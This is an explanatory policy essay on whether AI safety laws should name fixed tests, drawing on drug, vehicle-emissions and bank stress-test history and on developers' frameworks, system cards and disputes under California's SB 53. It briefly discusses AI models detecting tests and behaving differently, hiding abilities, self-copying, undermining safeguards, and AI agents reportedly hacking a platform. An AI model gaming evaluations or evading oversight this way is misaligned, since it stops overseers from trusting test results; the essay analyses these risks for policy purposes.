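In 1937 a US company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent that it had not tested for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The explicit wording on animal testing came with amendments in 1962, though people often date the requirement to the 1938 law. The amendments required companies to submit "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before testing a drug on people. *FDA Modernization Act 2.0* (Critser, 2023) says this was read as making animal tests compulsory.

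Congress removed the animal testing requirement in December 2022. Companies can still test on animals, but according to Hogan Lovells' *Congress, FDA advance policies to phase out animal testing*, they can now use cell-based tests, computer models or microphysiological systems (small devices that use living human cells to imitate an organ) instead.

It is hard to say how long this reform was overdue. Researchers reported a working lung on a chip in 2010, but a device that imitates one organ can't reveal everything a drug does to a whole body. For most of the time the law was in force, no adequate substitute existed, and a required animal test could have caught the poisonous medicine of 1937. The requirement became harmful gradually, as alternatives became good enough for particular drugs while the statute still required animal tests for all of them. Animals died unnecessarily, and for some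 drugs, developers spent time and money on a less informative test.

After Congress amended the statute, the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still referred to animal tests. Buntz (2025) reported that the Senate passed a bill to correct this in December 2025, almost three years after the reform. The Office of Congressman Buchanan's *House Passes FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) announced a vote in the House the following July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would give the agency up to a year after enactment to replace "animal" with "nonclinical" in its rules. The FDA had already announced in April 2025 that it would begin phasing out animal tests for some drugs, including monoclonal antibodies.

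The 1962 wording specified a kind of test but left the species, dose and pass mark open, so scientists could improve animal studies without asking Congress. The wording still became outdated when another kind of test became possible. A law that required "human uplift studies" of AI models would carry a similar risk.

### The European driving cycle

Carmakers in the EU used to measure fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions by running a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. Regulators last amended the cycle in the 1990s. According to *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), it was not designed to measure average fuel consumption. It came to be used for that anyway, and in 2009 the EU set binding emission targets based on its results, with penalties for carmakers that missed them.

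Official emissions then fell about 3 percent a year, compared with 1 percent before, but much of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a later report in the same series from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), combined data on 1.3 million cars from drivers' fuel records, company fleets and road tests. New cars' real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8 percent in 2001 and 39 percent in 2017. Over those years the official average fell by 30 percent, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while the estimated real average fell by only 10 percent.

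Most of the growth in the gap came from carmakers exploiting the test, as Goodhart's law would predict. For example, laboratories must set their rollers to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road, and carmakers submitted lower resistance values than independent testers measured. They also used the tolerances the procedure allowed. The gap tended to jump when a company redesigned a model, and it stopped growing after 2015, when carmakers had already met their targets. Tietge and colleagues caution that other things changed too, such as the declining share of diesel cars, and that carmakers may have run out of loopholes.

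Some carmakers went further and used software that detected the emissions test and cut pollution only during it. An AI model that can detect a test could produce misleading results in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

The ICCT documented the growing gap in 2012, and the EU began phasing in a new procedure, WLTP, in September 2017. By then a typical buyer was spending about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures suggested. Eleven countries that taxed cars on their official emissions lost about €10 billion in revenue in 2016 alone. Carmakers that reported realistic figures also had to spend more to meet their targets than those that did not.

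The fixed test had advantages. Laboratory conditions made results reproducible, and every car's official figure was measured the same way. Using the same test for every car also helped researchers expose the problem. If each carmaker had chosen its own test, the ICCT could not have tracked a single gap across 17 years and eight countries.

WLTP is more accurate than the old test, but it has also become less accurate over time. For cars registered in 2018, ICCT (2024) found a gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions of 32.7 percent under the old test and 7.7 percent under WLTP. The WLTP gap had risen to 14.1 percent by 2022. The EU can now check emissions more directly because new cars must carry a meter that records the fuel they use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analysed readings from about 8 million cars and found a gap of 19 percent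 for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2023, including ordinary hybrids. Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the procedure assumes that owners drive on electricity far more than they do.

Regulators corrected that assumption in 2025 and plan another correction for 2027. But newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reported in June that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Regulators with good data can see that a test is becoming inaccurate, but they still need politicians to accept the correction.

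### Bank stress tests, frozen and renewed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Federal Reserve to test regularly whether the largest US banks could survive a severe recession. The law leaves the details of the recession to the Fed, which publishes a new scenario each year with paths for unemployment, house prices and other variables. The Fed then estimates each bank's losses, and the result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. All the banks face the same scenario, so their results are comparable within a year, though less so between years.

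Even annual updates can be too slow. The Fed's February 2020 scenario had unemployment peaking at 10 percent, but by April the actual rate was above 14 percent. The Fed analysed additional scenarios that June and ran a second round of tests before the end of the year, without waiting for Congress.

An earlier stress test was not renewed in this way. In 1992 Congress required one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that finance a large part of the US mortgage market, and wrote much of the scenario into the law. The regulator's detailed version took effect in 2002. Both companies still met the test's capital requirement in early 2008, but the government took control of them that September. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated the test's statistical model, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices.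 Better assumptions might not have saved the companies, but people who relied on the test had been wrongly reassured.

This is probably the closest parallel to a pass mark for catastrophic AI risk, because the test was supposed to rule out a rare disaster and nobody could check it against everyday experience. Updating a test regularly also causes problems, though. Banks complain that changing scenarios make their capital requirements unpredictable, and their trade associations sued in 2024 over the secrecy of the Fed's models. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on its scenarios, which would make the test fairer to banks but also easier to optimise for.

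### How the EPA replaces a laboratory method

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) names laboratory methods in its water rules but lets anyone propose a substitute. A company with a new way of measuring lead, for instance, can apply for approval by showing that its method performs as well as an approved one. The older method usually remains valid, so laboratories don't all have to buy new equipment at once.

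How quickly regulators can approve a new test method depends on the procedure. For drinking water, a 1996 law lets the EPA approve an equally effective method by publishing a notice, without a full rulemaking. For wastewater, the EPA normally has to amend its regulations before a new method can be used nationwide. One batch of changes, proposed in October 2019, took 19 months to complete, which is longer than some AI benchmarks remain useful.

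The arrangement works because the limit is separate from the test method. The permitted amount of lead can stay the same while the instrument changes, and a chemist can check a new instrument on a sample containing a known amount of lead. In *For Government Use of AI, What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, Burtell and Toner (2024) pointed out that it took decades to work out which contaminants matter, how to detect them and how much is acceptable, and described AI researchers as still in the early stages of comparable work.

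AI testers have no sample containing a known amount of danger. The nearest equivalent might be a model in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability. Running a proposed test on that model would show whether the test can detect the ability, but not how much harm the ability could do.

### Why the old tests lasted

The table compares four possible causes of delay in the three long-running cases.

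| | TB 117 | Animal tests | European driving cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the test in a statute? | No, a bureau set it | Yes | No, it was in technical rules |
| Did an industry profit from the old test? | Yes, chemical companies | Less clearly; some drug companies wanted reform | Yes, carmakers |
| Was a replacement missing? | Not after the late 1990s | Yes, for most uses | Yes, until 2014 |
| Was there a duty to review? | No fixed schedule | No fixed schedule | From 2007, with no deadline |

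Only the animal testing requirement needed an act of the legislature to change it. California's bureau could have replaced TB 117 at any time, and the European Commission could amend the driving cycle with the approval of national experts. As with New York City's hiring formula, keeping the tests out of a statute allowed officials to change them but did not ensure that they would.

Industry interest probably mattered more in those two cases. The companies that sold flame retardants to furniture manufacturers defended TB 117 more determinedly than the manufacturers that had to pass it. If an AI law let developers satisfy Gatehouse by installing a particular kind of filter, the filter's suppliers would have a similar reason to defend the benchmark. Developers whose models passed easily would have little reason to complain.

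The lack of an agreed replacement is already a problem in AI. When Anthropic's tests of automated research stopped being informative, the company had to rely on a staff survey, much as drug regulators long relied on animal tests because they had nothing better. When no full replacement exists, a law can at least permit alternatives once they are good enough, as Congress did for drug testing in 2022.

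A duty to review helps only if it has a deadline and some evidence to inform it. A 2007 EU regulation required the Commission to keep vehicle test cycles under review and adapt them if they no longer reflected real driving, yet the replacement took another ten years. California's frontier AI law sets a yearly deadline, but only for recommending updates to its definitions.

### How far the comparison goes

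These cases are well known largely because something went wrong, so they can't show how often required tests become outdated. The EPA's rules contain many laboratory methods that have never caused a scandal. A random sample of required tests would probably look better than TB 117.

Fixed AI tests can become outdated much faster than the tests in these other fields. Sofa foam changed little between 1985 and 2013, and the European gap took 16 years to grow by 31 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified was abandoned 18 months after it was published. A five-year delay, roughly the time between the ICCT's first report and the introduction of WLTP, would be longer than the lifespans of three such benchmarks combined.

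Errors in the older tests were also easier to find. Investigators could count furniture fires, and drivers could compare their fuel bills with the official figures. AI catastrophes will probably be too rare to provide a comparable record.

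## Do developers choose weak tests when the method is left open?

The furniture and car tests did harm because officials kept requiring them for too long. If the law leaves the method open, a developer can drop an outdated test whenever it likes, but it can also pick a test that its model is sure to pass. The case for naming tests in law assumes that developers will often choose such tests. Their frameworks and system cards, and the first disputes under California's SB 53, provide some evidence on whether they do.

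### What counts as a weak test

A dangerous-capability evaluation is weak if a dangerous model could easily get a reassuring result, or if people outside the company can't tell whether it could. The table lists five kinds of weakness that outsiders could check for.

| Weakness | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy proxy | The developer tests whether the model is honest about hacking, not whether it can hack | Ask experts whether a dangerous model could pass |
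| Poor elicitation | One attempt at each Gatehouse network, with a bare prompt | Give a second team an attacker's budget |
| Lenient pass mark | The developer will release any model that solves fewer than 39 of the 40 networks | Ask what a model just under the mark could do |
| Missing risk | The developer runs Gatehouse but no biology test | Compare the tests with the risks listed in the law |
| Too little reported | "The model passed our cyber tests" | See whether a reader could repeat the test |

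A proxy task is too easy when a model can pass it for reasons that have little to do with the danger. A test is not weak just because its task is easier than a real attack.

A weak test also does not show that the developer wanted one, since it may have had nothing better. To support the premise, someone has to show that the developer could have used a stronger test or given a fuller report.

### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

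Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Each framework received between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, with more credit for firm commitments than for phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

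The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8. A framework that took the best provision for each criterion from the 12 would have scored 51 percent.

Some of the criteria concern testing directly. OpenAI scored 90 percent for explaining how its elicitation would match what a realistic attacker could do, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75, but five developers scored 0. Anthropic earned full marks for saying how often it would test, while seven developers earned 10 percent or less. Hardly any had a process for finding kinds of risk not already on their lists. None promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

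These scores are for documents, and a developer could test well but write little about it, or promise a lot and not do it. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a developer could earn credit for a capability threshold that was far too high. The scores are low partly because the criteria were deliberately demanding, based on practices that older industries took decades to develop. Most of the research team worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. The study is good evidence that most developers had committed to very little on paper, but much weaker evidence about how they tested.

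### xAI sets its own pass marks

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is an unusually clear case because it named public benchmarks and gave itself numerical limits. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) offered 15 percent as an example of a limit for the Virology Capabilities Test. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on that test, and the best language models of the time scored 35.4 percent. A model as capable as its rivals could have stayed under such a limit only by refusing to answer.

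xAI's fuller framework, published that August (xAI, 2025), named the virology test and three other tests of dangerous abilities: WMDP (multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons), BioLP-bench (finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol) and Cybench. xAI set no pass mark for any of the four. It set only two limits, and neither was based on a model's abilities. A model could be released if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions from a private set developed with SecureBio, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark.

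The biology limit at least concerns a relevant safeguard, but it may be too lenient if an attacker can keep rewording a blocked question. How lenient it is depends on the filter, because a filter that blocks a topic will probably block most rewordings too.

The MASK limit is harder to defend, because the benchmark was an easy proxy and the pass mark was lenient. MASK compares what a model says when asked a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI used it to decide whether the risk of losing control of a model was acceptable. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model that deceived people only when it had something important to gain might never lie on the benchmark, and xAI warned in the framework that a model may behave differently if it can recognise a test. Even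 a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

xAI did not apply even this limit to every model. The table shows the dishonesty rates of five Grok models. The rates for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1 Thinking come from Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their commitments. The others come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

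| Model | Dishonesty on MASK | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Released a month before the August 2025 framework |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Released a week after it; xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Just under the limit |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | xAI used a modified version of MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | xAI no longer counted obvious role-play as lying |

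The last change is reasonable, because a model that plays a character is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone. But xAI did not publish a score for Grok 4.6 under the earlier scoring, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 27 to 1.9 percent came from more lenient scoring rather than a more honest model.

On December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated the framework and declared that it complied with the new law. The update kept the same benchmarks and both limits. Once the law took effect, those limits had legal force, although no legislator had chosen them.

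They lasted six months. In the version that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) named no benchmarks and gave no numerical limits. It said it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" and would judge each risk against unstated acceptance criteria. The new version is broader in other ways. xAI added harmful manipulation to the risks, promised a full assessment at least once a year, and made evaluations a condition of public release.

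The change fits the prediction that SB 53's penalties would encourage vaguer frameworks, but xAI may have removed the numbers for other reasons. It took much of the new wording from the EU's code of practice, and some of the old benchmarks were no longer informative for leading models.

Outsiders have lost a way to check xAI's claims. In August 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 was below its framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, and cited the framework's June version, which contains no threshold figures. The model scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, about three times the expert average. xAI may have a sensible internal threshold above that score, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

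### The same risk at OpenAI

OpenAI's approach to losing control of a model is more relevant. Its framework separates several abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, including working independently for long periods, hiding abilities during tests, copying itself and undermining safeguards. It also describes what the company would want to establish before relying on its protections, for example that the model cannot cause severe harm on its own. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 50 percent for setting out such conditions, while eight of the 12 developers got 0.

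These abilities are much closer to the danger than lying on a set of questions is. But OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. Google DeepMind similarly calls its capability levels for misalignment "exploratory" and has not said what risk it would accept at them. xAI had a precise limit, but on something of doubtful relevance. A law that simply required a number would have favoured that approach over OpenAI's, which addressed a relevant concern that OpenAI could not measure well.

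### Disputes under SB 53

OpenAI's lack of a good autonomy test became a legal issue in February 2026, when the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

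*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy. It said that proxy tests and its own experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and OpenAI had not followed it. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

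If OpenAI's reading is right, its decision to leave out the safeguards depended on tests that it had chosen and that it admitted were imperfect. A better test named in law might have changed the outcome. If the Midas Project's reading is right, the cyber result alone should have triggered the safeguards, so the choice of autonomy test did not matter. OpenAI would then have chosen an adequate test and ignored its result, and naming a test in law would not prevent that.

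Gallagher makes a different complaint about Google. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. If Google did run them, the fault was in its reporting, and the testing itself may have been good.

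The state's known investigation of OpenAI concerns an incident, not a choice of test. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it served the subpoena in late September as part of an inquiry into the "Hugging Face incident", a hack by OpenAI's AI agents named after a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the incident. None of these cases is an established breach of SB 53.

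Anthropic's choice of document may matter more than any of these disputes. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they also considered it more comprehensive, so the top score of 34 percent belongs to a document that Anthropic did not publish to meet the law. Anthropic can be credited with promising more than it had to, but even a company with relatively strong commitments kept its legally binding ones modest, which would leave an auditor who checked only compliance with little to hold it to.

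### What a system card should report

Outsiders could judge more of these disputes if system cards contained the right details. In McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a group of researchers who had consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks developers to explain:

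- what threat the test represents, and what result would rule the danger in or out;
- how many questions it contains and how graders marked the answers;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards and what elicitation;
- the average and best results, the number of runs and the uncertainty;
- how people performed on the same test, who those people were, or why a human comparison would not make sense;
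- what they concluded, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

When some of these details could help an attacker, the developer can leave them out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test. A company could report a poor test perfectly, but readers could then see how poor it was.

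Whether safeguards are on during a test changes what the result measures. Suppose two models each answer 2 percent of dangerous biology questions in their released form. One has little ability in virology, while the other can outperform experts but refuses nearly all the questions. A user who got round the refusals, or someone who stole the model, would gain far more from the second. A developer could therefore make a dangerous model look harmless by publishing only the results with safeguards. It would exaggerate the danger of its product if it published only the results without them.

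xAI published both kinds of result for Grok 4.20. Without safeguards, the model scored 54 percent on the virology test, against 22 percent for the human experts. With them, it answered 2 percent or less of harmful chat requests, even when testers used known tricks to get round its refusals. But on AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud with tools, it complied 30 percent of the time. Anyone who saw only the chat results would have thought the safeguards much more dependable than they were.

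The same card falls short of STREAM in other ways. It gives no margins of error or number of runs for the dangerous-capability tests, and doesn't specify what score would have been alarming. Customers can use Grok 4.20 as a single agent or as several agents working together, but xAI reported dangerous-capability results only for the single agent. xAI also wrote in the card that the model did worse than people on a genetic cloning test, although the card's table shows the model scoring 67 percent and people 60.

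McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found system cards often omitted basic methods or human comparisons, and that some developers reported results only with safeguards on. This evidence does not show how common each omission is, or whether cards have improved since 2025.

xAI's reporting has improved. Nolan (2025) found that it had released Grok 4 that July without any system card, while saying that it had run internal evaluations. A first card followed in August, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so public criticism or the example of other companies may have had more to do with it than the law. The Grok 4.6 card, a year later, runs to about 40 pages. For that model, xAI gave outside evaluators a version without restrictions, and it says that they corroborated its cyber results. The published test results became more detailed while the framework was losing its numbers.

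### Self-interest or an immature science?

Developers have a motive to find their models harmless. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Having a motive does not prove that developers acted on it, and many of the weaknesses in their tests would exist without it.

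The framework scores help separate the two explanations. The table shows the median score in each group of criteria and the score a framework would get if it combined the best provisions of all 12 developers.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 28% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

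In risk analysis, where developers have to define acceptable risk and measurable thresholds, even the combined score is low, which suggests that nobody has solved the problem. Governance measures such as appointing an executive to be responsible for risk or involving internal auditors require no new science, yet the median score for such an executive was 0, and seven of the 12 developers scored 0 on internal audit. Elicitation falls between the two. OpenAI showed that a company can describe a serious approach, but five others described none, though some of them are much smaller and may have fewer people to do the work.

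The evidence therefore supports the claim that developers with a free choice often promise and report less than they could. It is much less clear that they pick weak tests when they know of strong ones, though advocates of named tests often rely on that premise.

Some developers have used their freedom to make tests harder. When OpenAI tested o3 on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory mistakes, it had the model write its own answers, which it considered more difficult and more realistic. A law that named the original version might have discouraged the change. OpenAI itself also disclosed the Hugging Face incident and then asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company gives up less by supporting a tougher law once an incident has made one likely, but that support is still hard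 to reconcile with the idea that developers always prefer the weakest rule available.

Comparing how hard developers work on different kinds of test would provide better evidence. If they consistently left more room for improvement on dangerous-capability evaluations than on the benchmarks they use to sell their models, the difficulty of the science would not explain the difference.

In a small example from the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reported several coding and engineering results at the "xhigh" effort setting, but all its biology and cyber results at the lower "high" setting. On the four benchmarks with results at both settings, the extra effort added between 0.6 and 7 points. The choice may be innocent, because xAI also ran many of its commercial tests only at "high", and the older model it used for comparison had no higher setting. A regulator would need the same comparison for dozens of models.

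With that many models, it could also look for scores that cluster just below a developer's limit. Grok 4.1 scored 49 percent on a test with a limit of 50, which could easily be a coincidence, but ten such results probably would not be. This check works only while developers publish numerical limits.

STREAM asks whether a developer wrote down in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. With dated records, an evaluator could also see whether companies revise their tests and thresholds mainly after bad results or equally often after good ones. OpenAI published its clarification about long-range autonomy in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose release depended on that clarification. A dated record from before the tests would have shown whether OpenAI already read its framework that way.

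## Would named tests give developers more certainty at lower cost?

A developer that chooses its own tests risks having a regulator or court later decide that they were inadequate. A named test would reduce that risk. If the law required Gatehouse with a fixed set-up, a developer would know what it had to do and could reserve staff and computing months ahead. Competitors would have to pay for the same test, so a careful company would not be at a disadvantage to one that spent less on testing. If several states accepted the same result, the developer could run the test once for all of them. A judge could check the logs instead of hearing experts argue about whether the testing was adequate.

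A definite rule might prevent the kind of uncertainty seen in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI and the Midas Project read the same commitment differently, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that the case might become the first test of SB 53. But the disputed wording was in OpenAI's own framework, so the company could have avoided the argument without a new law by drafting more carefully.

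Some uncertainty also benefits the public. A developer that does not know how much elicitation a regulator will expect may do extra to be safe. If the law requires ten attempts at each network, the developer has little legal reason to make more.

### The Massachusetts dispute

The Massachusetts Senate's proposal for outside evaluations every 120 days has divided the industry, largely over certainty. The companies involved disagree about whether a state should require evaluations before anyone has settled how to do them. None of them seems to have asked for a named test.

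Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to legislators twice in July. In the first letter, they opposed an annual compliance audit in an earlier version of the bill, arguing that no credible or standardised system of AI auditors existed and that companies would face inconsistent evaluations and "process for process's sake" (CCIA, 2026). Six days later, they made the same case against an amendment in the House (CCIA, 2026).

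The trade groups' claim that the burden would fall hardest on small businesses and startups was weak, because under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, the audit would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The amendment also included an outside evaluation of the models at least every 180 days, which the trade groups did not discuss. A lack of testing standards is a bigger problem for that evaluation than for a compliance audit.

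Google has raised the harder objection that no testing standards exist yet, which would leave both the results and compliance uncertain, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary of press reporting, *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*. The Senate's text supports this objection. The Massachusetts Senate's press release, *Economic Development Bill* (2026), describes the requirement as "in-depth, independent safety testing", but the amendment does not expressly oblige evaluators to run a test. A developer could not tell from the text whether it had to pay for a few weeks of reading or several months of experiments. It also could not predict the verdict, because evaluators could choose different tests and settings.

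OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois's annual audit. In August letters to legislators, its policy executives warned of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "just means confusion". He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

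The Illinois audit is less standardized than a car inspection. A car inspector applies the same tests to every car, while an Illinois auditor checks each developer against that developer's own framework. If other states copied the Illinois law, state rules would be more consistent, but the companies' test results would be no easier to compare.

OpenAI also warns that the evaluations would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Under the Senate's amendment, however, the evaluations follow a set schedule and are not a condition of release, and the state could not use the findings to stop development. The evaluations might still cause delays if the same employees had to prepare a release and answer an evaluator's questions. A named test with a pass mark would delay releases more directly, because a developer would have to finish it before releasing the model.

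At the federal level, OpenAI has asked for something closer to a fixed procedure. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described companies submitting models for government cyber tests before the government had finished its testing framework. He concluded that federal and state governments both needed "a consistent and repeatable approach". He wanted CAISI to have a central role and thought states should not carry out highly technical reviews. He did not ask Congress to name a benchmark. An agency could publish a repeatable procedure and revise it, which would give developers much of the certainty they want.

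Anthropic and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project support the Massachusetts proposal. At an event that Anthropic sponsored, its head of North American government affairs, Brian Peters, said that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework" (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). He added that the government needs the power to act on what evaluators find, which the Massachusetts proposal would not provide.

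Evaluators would choose the method, which fits Anthropic's opposition to named tests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the public broadcaster KQED that the company had worried about SB 1047 because complying with "all these precise tests would be too rigid" and the tests would soon go out of date. The bill named no benchmark, so by "tests" he probably meant its detailed testing duties.

### Immaturity as an argument against any duty

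Those who warn of lock-in argue that the law should leave the testing method open because the science is immature. Google and the trade groups cite the same immaturity to argue that even a duty that leaves the method open is too uncertain. A legislator who accepted both arguments could not require any outside testing until the science matured.

A named test would answer part of Google's objection, since developers would know what to run, but it would also fix in law a method that may be poor. Legislators therefore have to decide whether uncertainty about what evaluators will do is worse than a predictable but weak test. Casper and colleagues' argument for early process rules favours accepting some uncertainty, because required assessments help produce the missing knowledge.

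Virginia has chosen to study the question first. According to CCIA, a new state law, SB 384, directs a state department to examine whether independent organisations could verify AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. The department must consider whether "measurable and objective metrics" exist, which technical standards are available, how other states approach the problem, what it would cost to oversee such a scheme, and whether the state could license the verifiers. CCIA says Connecticut has taken a similar approach.

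It is sensible to ask whether objective metrics exist before naming a test, but their existence would not be enough to justify a pass mark. An objective metric, such as the number of Gatehouse networks a model breaks into, can still be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

The Massachusetts Senate would combine a study with an evaluation mandate. The state's attorney general would publish standards for evaluators' qualifications and explore licensing them, including for work on harms below the catastrophic level, much as Virginia is doing. But the evaluation duty could begin on January 1, 2027, while the attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to produce this plan. With one evaluation due every 120 days, a developer might have to complete three before it knew which evaluators the state considered qualified.

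The obvious remedy is a delay. The audits that legislators dropped from California's SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow, according to Kodama on the Effective Altruism Forum. Kodama thought four years was longer than necessary, because large accounting firms could hire experts from existing research groups. A fixed future date also gives evaluators much more reason to train staff than a study with no mandate would, because they know they will have customers.

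### What an evaluation costs

There is little public information on what companies pay outside evaluators. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an AI audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing the technology. Both groups were discussing AI audits in general, before most of today's frontier tests existed.

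Figures for individual parts of the work are more useful. They range from about $4,000 in computing for ten attempts at every Gatehouse network to $1.9 million for the laboratory trial with novices. METR used about $400,000 in AI model credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free. Because METR was investigating an actual attack, that figure is high for a routine evaluation.

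The table uses these figures to estimate the annual cost of testing one model three times a year. It assumes that a week of an expert's time costs $10,000, including overheads. The lower estimate covers five sets of tests, each as expensive to run as Gatehouse, and 20 weeks of expert work per evaluation. The higher estimate covers 100 weeks of work, as much computing as METR's investigation, and two laboratory trials a year.

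| Cost | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, per evaluation | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Expert time, per evaluation | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Three evaluations | $660,000 | $4,200,000 |
| Laboratory trials with novices, per year | None | $3,800,000 |
| Total per year | $660,000 | $8,000,000 |

California's law counts a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the lower estimate is about 0.13 percent of revenue and the higher one is 1.6 percent. Testing several models would cost more, though the developer could reuse many of the tasks and much of the software. For the largest developers, whose revenue is many times the threshold, even the higher estimate would be a small share of revenue.

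Expert time makes up most of the lower estimate, and a named test would save only some of it. Evaluators would no longer have to design the tasks or argue about which ones to use, but they would still have to adapt the software to each model, read the records and interpret the results. Running the test carelessly would reduce that work but make the result less informative.

Sharing a test can save more, since five developers that each built an equivalent of the $2.9 million biology benchmark would spend $14.5 million. But developers can share a benchmark without being required to by law, as several already do with the Virology Capabilities Test. NTIA records a proposal for a standards board that would spare companies from each paying to develop audit standards.

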